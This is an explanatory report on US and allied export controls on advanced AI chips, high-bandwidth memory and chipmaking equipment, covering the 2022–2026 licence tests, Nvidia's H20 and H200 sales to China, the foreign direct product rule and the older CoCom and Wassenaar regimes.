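# Export controls on advanced computing and their effects on AI in China and Russia

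## What do export controls on computing restrict, and who supplies what AI needs?

An export control requires a company to get a licence from its government before it sends goods, software or know-how to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have applied such controls to the computing hardware used for artificial intelligence (AI). Exporters need a licence to sell Chinese companies the most powerful AI chips, the memory used with them and the machines that make both. Russia faces a much wider ban, which covers nearly all advanced electronics.

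These controls have a chance of working only because a few companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, make products that AI developers cannot easily get elsewhere.

### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's answers improve. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to compute a response to a user's request. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each multiplication splits into many small calculations that do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few of these at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first designed for video games, does thousands. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and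 colleagues, 2026) traces how GPUs have become more specialised for this work. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading designer, began adding units that each multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third in a single tick of the chip's clock. Each unit does 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick, and one chip holds hundreds of these units.

Even so, chip speeds have grown more slowly than the computing demand of large models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled their speed at 16-bit arithmetic about every 17 months, by the same paper's estimate, while the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Developers make up much of the difference by buying more chips. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of them, according to the research group Epoch AI. A developer's total computing power, usually called "compute", depends on the number and speed of its chips, so a government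 can limit it by restricting either.

Memory is a separate constraint. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the capacity and speed of GPU memory doubled about every 3.3 years, far more slowly than arithmetic speed. The gap matters most in inference, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new word of an answer, and its arithmetic units sit idle in the meantime.

### What is inside an AI chip

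The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package with several dies in it. An AI chip has a logic die, which does the arithmetic. Its computing power depends largely on how many transistors the factory can fit on it, and current equipment cannot print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking ordinary memory dies, sits beside the logic die. An interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense wiring, lies under both and carries data between them along thousands of short paths. Packaging joins these parts together. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell, which combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one GPU.

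Any of these parts can limit production. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, and a packaging fault can ruin working logic and memory. A country that makes many logic dies but little HBM can produce few leading AI chips, and Epoch AI places China roughly in this position in 2026.

### Who makes what

Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design chips but own no chip factories. Nvidia dominates the market partly because of CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia but have done little to reduce its dominance. China's leading chip designer is Huawei, with its Ascend line.

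TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies for Nvidia and AMD. Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest GPUs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was still building up its HBM output in 2026.

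Chip factories depend on machines made by other companies. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern on the silicon, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints the finest patterns. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. SMIC uses an older technique, deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and has to expose the same layer several times to get fine detail, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Tokyo Electron in Japan and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research make much of the other equipment, such as the machines that deposit thin films of material and etch them away. Withholding a machine, or the engineers and spare parts that keep it running, restricts a buyer more than withholding a single chip, because the buyer loses all the chips the machine would have made.

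Epoch AI reports that specialists who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. China's main alternative to Nvidia thus used parts from companies that the controls were meant to keep out of its reach, which is evidence of both China's dependence on foreign suppliers and gaps in the controls.

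### Licences, re-exports and listed buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules in the United States. Its Export Administration Regulations deal largely with "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations, says that "a relatively small percentage" of exports require a licence application.

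An export may need a licence because of what the item is or how it will be used. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, defined by technical characteristics, and a chart showing which countries each needs a licence for. For AI chips, the main characteristic is computing performance. Controls based on use can apply even to ordinary items. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes one such control, which requires a licence for goods bound for a Chinese factory that makes advanced logic chips, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial" if the factory is Chinese-owned, and case by case if a multinational owns it.

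The licence requirement can also depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. A listed company can avoid this restriction by buying through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to cover affiliates that are at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

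American export rules still apply to goods after they leave the country. If a distributor in Singapore resells an American server to China, the sale is a re-export and can need a licence, just as a direct sale would. A transfer between two companies within one foreign country can need one too. Officials use the term diversion when a good ends up with a buyer or use that no licence would cover. US law also covers some goods that have never been in the United States, because they contain American parts or because their makers used American technology. The rule on goods made with American technology, called the foreign direct product rule, gives Washington some control over factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

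US Treasury sanctions are broader than export controls because they can also cover imports and financial dealings. The Entity List does not itself bar a company from selling to Americans or using American banks, but full Treasury sanctions do. In practice the categories overlap, especially for Russia, where export controls are part of the sanctions. The EU also treats export controls as part of its sanctions on Russia. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced on 25 November 2026 that the bloc was restricting trade with 15 more Russian entities for supporting the country's military industry.

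### From CoCom to Wassenaar

For most of the Cold War, the West coordinated its efforts to deny technology to its rivals through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in January 1950 with the United States and six West European countries as members. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described CoCom in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). It had no treaty and no means of enforcement. Its members kept common lists of embargoed goods, met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions, and had to agree unanimously. For some years, until 1957, they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union.

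American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. The embargo list also shrank, from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976. Computers remained a source of dispute. The historian Frank Cain recounts in *Computers and the Cold War* how the United States kept Britain's cooperation by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. The current rules on AI chips also restrict faster chips more tightly than slower ones.

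CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42. China has never belonged. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* describes it as "not directed against any state or group of states". Members agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, but each decides alone whether to allow a particular sale. That suited the 1990s, when the main worry was arms reaching unstable regions. It is poorly suited to holding back a named rival, and Russia, a principal target of Western controls since 2022, can veto changes to the lists.

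*Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late-2024 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that adding a technology to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list can take up to three years. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and any decision to expel one would need Russia's vote. According to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a 2025 review by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Russian vetoes led the EU and a growing number of governments to adopt, on their own, controls that members had discussed at Wassenaar. In September 2024, the United States offered an incentive in the form of a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on technologies such as quantum computing and chipmaking. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies involved.

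Even without Russia's veto, Wassenaar might well have deadlocked over China, since CSIS also notes that European governments are wary of any new regime that would openly single out China. The allied response to the two sets of American controls in 2022 supports this. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced restrictions much like the American ones, and in return the United States exempted goods made in their territory from its new requirements. With the China rules eight months later, the United States acted first and tried to get others to follow afterwards. BIS could say only that it had "briefed and consulted" its allies.

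### What the controls are for

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning for controls on both China and Russia in one speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), three weeks before the China rules came out. The United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan dropped that standard for foundational technologies such as leading-edge processors and memory, where the aim was now "as large of a lead as possible". *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a note from the law firm Covington, treats the October rules as an application of that policy.

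Sullivan spoke of imposing costs on Russia and, over time, degrading its "battlefield capabilities". He said the measures had already forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He gave no evidence for this in the speech, and if dishwasher chips are good enough, the army needed advanced chips less than his argument assumes.

The official announcements differ in the same way. BIS's *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022) targets the defence, aerospace and maritime industries, and covers many kinds of electronics that Russia could previously buy without a licence. It does not mention AI, so any harm to Russian AI is a by-product of an attempt to weaken a war effort. The BIS announcement on China does mention AI, and links advanced chips and supercomputers to weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems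 and the surveillance of citizens. The controls on China are therefore judged by the gap between Chinese and American capabilities, and those on Russia by what the army can still build and at what price.

Those stated aims for China are military and humanitarian, but the same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system, so a rule about chips affects both uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose more broadly, as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for leading AI models "for military and civilian purposes". The official language has also shifted. When BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 rule on remote access (the use of chips over a network from a data centre in another country), it paired national security with a commitment to spread American technology around the world for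 legitimate commercial purposes.

Selling widely conflicts with withholding selectively, so the rules have moved back and forth. Restrictions began before October 2022. Late that August, Nvidia and AMD received notices that certain chips for China now needed a licence, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster sees a steady expansion since then, "albeit in fits and starts".

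| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The United States puts Huawei on the Entity List. |
| May 2020 | BIS extends US law to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. |
| 24 February 2022 | The United States announces sweeping controls on Russia, and partners plan similar ones. |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines for China. |
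| July–September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, begins to require licences for more advanced chipmaking machines. |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens its limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 ones. |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts sales of HBM to China. |
| January–May 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, then says it will not enforce it. |
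| September–November 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, then suspends the change. |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. |
| 19 November 2026 | A BIS rule on remote access takes effect and adds licence requirements for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. |

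## Which chips need a licence, and what may be sold to China?

Whether an AI chip needs a licence for China depends mostly on a few numbers from its data sheet. Since 2022 BIS has changed both which numbers it uses and the limits it sets on them, and Nvidia has twice designed chips to fall just under those limits. The policy on granting licences has changed even more. By 2026 the US government was willing to license a chip more than three times as powerful as its 2023 limit, and the Chinese government was turning away most of these chips.

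### The 2022 test, and the chips that passed it

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of 7 October, required a licence to export a chip to China if it met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions together, and have a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial.

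Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations and 300 trillion 16-bit operations both score 4,800. BIS took the theoretical peak from the manufacturer's brochure and, where formats gave different scores, used the highest.

The limits sat just below Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,832, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second.

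It made sense for BIS to consider link speed, because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links make a chip less useful in a big cluster. But the rule covered only chips that met both the processing and link-speed thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing the links alone. Nvidia did this with the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 the following spring, which matched the A100 and H100 at AI arithmetic but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. From the arrival of the H800 until BIS changed the test in October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the full processing power of the H100, Nvidia's best chip. The slower links reduced performance, but by less than the cut in link speed suggests, since developers can arrange for a chip to keep calculating while its data is in transit.

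### The 2023 test

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The new test dropped the speed of the links, as National Law Review noted at the time, and relied on arithmetic alone. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It defines two measures:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

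Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

TPP is total processing performance. MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations, and TPP equals the 2022 score. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies that use modern, three-dimensional transistors. The two measures combine as follows for a data-centre chip going to China.

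| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence (presumption of denial) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence (presumption of denial) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
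| Any other combination | | Nothing under this test |

The performance density limit stops buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100's 826-square-millimetre die into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the limit of 4,800. But each would have the same performance density as the whole chip, 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04, so it would still need a licence.

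The rule is less strict for gaming chips. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside the test if its TPP is below 4,800, and needs only a notification above that. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries to make diversion harder. It generally presumed approval for those countries, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

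Some companies had asked for more warning of such changes. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The 2023 rule took effect on 17 November, but in October the US government told Nvidia to immediately stop shipping its most powerful chips to China.

The next table applies both tests to Nvidia's chips, using the company's published specifications.

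| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 test? | Licence under 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
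| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the 2023 test. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the rule restricts a wider range of densities. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 must still have a density below 3.2, so the H20 needed a die of more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used an 814 square millimetre die, the same size as the H100's, with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off. The rule therefore made the H20 expensive to produce relative to its computing power.

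In practice, Nvidia had to keep the TPP of a single-die chip below 2,400 to sell it without a notification. Even at the maximum die size of about 850 square millimetres, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 that triggers a notification.

### What TPP leaves out

The H20 has 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but about 20% more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth. The 2022 rule limited data transfer but explicitly excluded connections to "volatile memories", the category that includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 2023 rule had no limit on data transfer, so the H20 could also have the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second of links to other chips.

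Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write an answer, because the chip must read the weights again for each new word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read all the weights at most 48 times a second, which limits a single answer to 48 words or word-parts per second. The limit is 57 for the H20 and 69 for the H200. By this measure, BIS allowed a better chip than the one it banned.

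The comparison makes the H20 look somewhat better than it is. A busy service answers many users with each reading of the weights, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. Arithmetic speed is also the limit when the model first reads a long prompt, and in most of training, where an H20 takes six to seven times as long as an H100. TPP was a reasonable measure for a policy aimed at training, but it became a worse one as developers began to train models by having them write huge numbers of trial answers, and to sell models that reason at length before they reply. A limit on arithmetic alone will also restrict less of what a buyer needs if memory bandwidth keeps growing more slowly than arithmetic speed.

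### The control on memory

In December 2024 BIS began controlling HBM itself, using a new measure called memory bandwidth density, which is a memory stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A stack needs a licence if its density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 to 120 square millimetres, a density of around 7. BIS said that every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

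The control covers memory that a manufacturer sells separately, which a company such as Huawei could package with its own logic dies. It does not cover memory inside a finished AI chip, which BIS judges by its processor. So for several months after the HBM rule, a Chinese company could not buy a stack of HBM3 from Samsung without a licence but could buy an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of it. The distinction has some logic, since memory inside an Nvidia chip is hard to reuse and loose memory would help China build a rival chip, but it left the H20's memory, its main strength, unrestricted.

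### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The published limits did not change, so the H20 still passed the 2023 test. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

The US government reversed this policy three months later. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the Trump administration said it would take 15% of the revenue from the sales. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to late October were about $50 million, far less than its write-off in the spring.

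### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD could sell the comparable MI325X there, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 and a fifth more memory bandwidth.

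BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. These chips still need a licence, but BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside both limits. Introl, a data-centre services company, calculates in *BIS Reverses Course* that AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, which suggests that BIS chose the 21,000 limit to fit that chip.

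The exporter also has to certify several things:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales will not delay any American order, or take factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network, and the application lists any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
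- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test each shipment there, by sampling, to confirm the chips' specifications.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if a chip would go to China directly from another country, or if a Chinese company wants it for a data centre abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each chip into the United States before sending it to China. This allows for the testing and lets the government collect a charge. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the charge as a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States. Taxing them when they leave would have raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

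### How many H200s has China received?

Very few H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had American licences but that deliveries were still negligible. The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), another Reuters story. By November, AsiaOne reports, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Washington had approved ten buyers, so if none received much more than that, the total in mainland China is in the tens of thousands and at most around 100,000.

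Nvidia's accounts suggest a similar number of chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Assuming a price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

Reuters also reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for all of these chips, each would have cost about $4,000, which is implausibly low. Perhaps the buyers had not yet paid for most of them, or Nvidia recorded the sales elsewhere, or the 600,000 figure is too high. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the figure is right, most of the chips that US law counts as having reached China have not entered the mainland.

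Beijing's policy explains most of the shortfall in H200 deliveries to China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten approved buyers had that allowance, Washington would have let them have about a million chips, and no more than a tenth of those got in. Hong Kong was not much of an alternative, since it lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). American licensing may explain part of the delay before the summer, but it cannot explain why chips sat in a warehouse across the border from their buyers.

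Even after the first deliveries, Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China for the following quarter, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. On 17 November, Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The same day, Nvidia announced a committee to oversee national security and export compliance, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Huang had lobbied for months to open the Chinese market. So the halt looks like Nvidia's own decision, made under political pressure at home and with little business to lose.

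### Should the United States sell weaker chips?

US officials argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American products. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy more of them, and the revenue pays for Nvidia's research. An older version of the argument appears in the comments on the 2022 rule, where a member of Congress relayed a warning that Chinese products would fill any gap American companies left.

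Selling chips to China creates dependence only if China is willing to buy them. Beijing limits imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it can let in enough H200s to relieve a shortage without letting them take over the market. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted in January 2026 that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already describing China as "rejecting" the chip.

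While Huawei's production falls short of demand, it sells everything it makes, so an H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's total computing power. Supporters of these sales argue that each H200 takes a sale from Huawei and deprives it of money for its next chip. That would be right if Huawei had chips it could not sell.

Opponents focus on that total. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change could shrink the gap between the best restricted chip and the best one China may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios fit a leading Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 56,000, compared first with the H20 and then with the H200. The remaining gap is arguably still large, and will grow again as Nvidia releases new models while the ceiling stays fixed. But a company can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, if it can afford the extra electricity and networking,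 so the number of chips matters as much as their quality. The 2026 rule limits that number only loosely, because the cap is half of American shipments of the same product and rises with every H200 that Nvidia sells at home.

To prevent military use, the government requires exporters to rule out military buyers and requires buyers to screen their own customers. In 2022, BIS itself gave the best reason to doubt these checks when it wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence research, makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses. Nothing in the 2026 rule explains why this has become easier. A seller's certificate is reliable only if the seller knows what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

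The chip sales to China in 2026 were too small to settle the argument over them. A few tens of thousands of chips probably do little for China's military, but they also do little to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, which is a common defence of the sales. Sales large enough to keep developers on that software would also be large enough to raise concerns about military use.

### Controls on the models themselves

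Anyone with a copy of the file containing a trained model's weights can run the model without having owned the chips that trained it, so a government that restricts chips has some reason to restrict weights too. BIS tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights, since anyone could already download them.

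Most of the AI Diffusion Rule was about chips. It would have divided the world into three groups: 18 close allies with few restrictions, countries under arms embargoes with almost no access, and everyone else with quotas. The standard quota was 790 million TPP per country through the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. For a year and a half, exporters were unsure which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on chips made abroad.

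The government has not given up controlling models, despite the end of 4E091. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department directed the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, apparently because the models were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department then authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a notice from the law firm Mayer Brown cited in the paper. By November, Anthropic was again releasing its newest models to the public.

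Unlike 4E091, the June directive restricted the use of a model as well as the transfer of its weights. It was also much less targeted than the controls on chips. A chip licence can name the buyer and the address, but the developer of an online model with millions of users does not know the nationality of most of them. The first attempt to license access to such a model cut off Americans and allies along with everyone else.

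## How can American rules bind a foreign factory?

TSMC makes chips in Taiwan and ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so their sales to China need not pass through the United States. American law can still apply because of the tools used to make the product, the American parts inside it, or the American citizens who work on it.

### The foreign direct product rule

BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the regulations that defines how far American export law extends, contains about a dozen versions of the foreign direct product rule. Most of them work through the same steps:

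1. **Product.** The foreign-made item must be of a type that the version covers.
2. **American input.** The item must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a factory where an essential machine does. Testing machines count as essential, and the machine itself can have been built anywhere.
3. **Destination or buyer.** The item must be going to a particular country, company or use.
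4. **Knowledge.** The seller must know where the item is going. Under BIS's definition, it is enough to be aware of a high probability, and a seller who avoids finding out gets no protection.

An item that meets every condition is "subject to" American law. The seller then has to check whether the sale needs a licence, and many sales do not.

The rule's broad reach comes mostly from its second condition, which concerns machines. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so almost any advanced chip meets this condition, whoever designed it. The versions of the rule differ mainly in the products and buyers they cover.

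BIS had used a narrow version of the foreign direct product rule for decades, mostly for goods that were themselves sensitive enough to control. In May 2020 it wrote a version for a single company, Huawei. Huawei was already on the Entity List, but TSMC could still make its chips because they were not American. The new version covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, so in August 2020 BIS extended the rule to anything, including unfinished wafers, made with specified American electronics, computing or telecoms technology if Huawei was a party to the deal or the item would go into a Huawei product. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

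BIS marks the companies that this version covers with a footnote on the Entity List, and it has since added other footnotes for other groups. The Export Compliance Training Institute, which trains exporters, describes the 2022 version for Chinese organisations in advanced computing as a reuse of the Huawei "playbook". In December 2024 BIS added two versions for chipmaking machines, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* sets out. These are the versions that matter most for AI in China:

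| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei ("footnote 1"), 2020 | Anything made with specified American technology | Huawei and other marked companies, in any country |
| "Footnote 4", 2022 | Anything made with a slightly longer list of American technology | Marked Chinese organisations, in any country |
| Advanced computing, 2022 | AI chips above the BIS limits, and computers containing them | China at first, now any country |
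| Supercomputer, 2022 | Anything made with specified American technology | A supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment, 2024 | Named types of advanced machine | China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo |
| "Footnote 5", 2024 | Many other chipmaking machines | Marked companies, and factories making advanced chips in those places |

The rules define a "supercomputer" as a system that performs at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second within about 1,200 cubic metres, so a large AI cluster can qualify. Separate American rules for Russia cover far more kinds of goods.

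The two versions for machines go further than the others at the second step. A machine meets the condition if it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. Nearly all machines contain such chips, so a toolmaker cannot avoid the rule by designing its machines without American technology.

### A chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan

Suppose a Shanghai company that is not on any list designs a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 and orders it from TSMC. The chip exceeds the 4,800 limit, so the advanced computing version of the rule covers it. TSMC's factory depends on American machines, which meets the second condition. Any destination meets the third, and TSMC knows where its customer is based. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to deliver the chip, which BIS would refuse by default. Sending the chips to the company's subsidiary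 in Singapore would not help, because the licence requirement also depends on where the parent company has its headquarters.

The design can also fall under American law. If the Shanghai engineers used controlled American design software, the file they send to TSMC is a "direct product" of that software. The advanced computing version of the rule covers chip designs that Chinese companies develop for manufacture.

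With a TPP of 1,000, the same chip would fall outside the advanced computing version of the rule, and TSMC could sell it without a licence if it could show that the figure was right. TSMC makes phone processors for the Chinese companies Oppo and Xiaomi, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei cannot buy even phone processors from TSMC, because the version of the rule that applies to Huawei has no performance limit.

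### American parts and American people

The de minimis rule is based on what a product contains rather than how it was made. For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made product falls under American law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. For a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination count towards the total.

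For some goods BIS sets the threshold at zero, so one American part is enough to bring them under American rules. The zero threshold applies to certain lithography machines bound for factories that make advanced logic chips. It also applies to machines that are covered by the two 2024 versions of the foreign direct product rule and contain a controlled American chip.

In October 2022 BIS also barred "US persons" from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, even when no American goods are involved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, wherever they are. The rule builds on an older ban on helping with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

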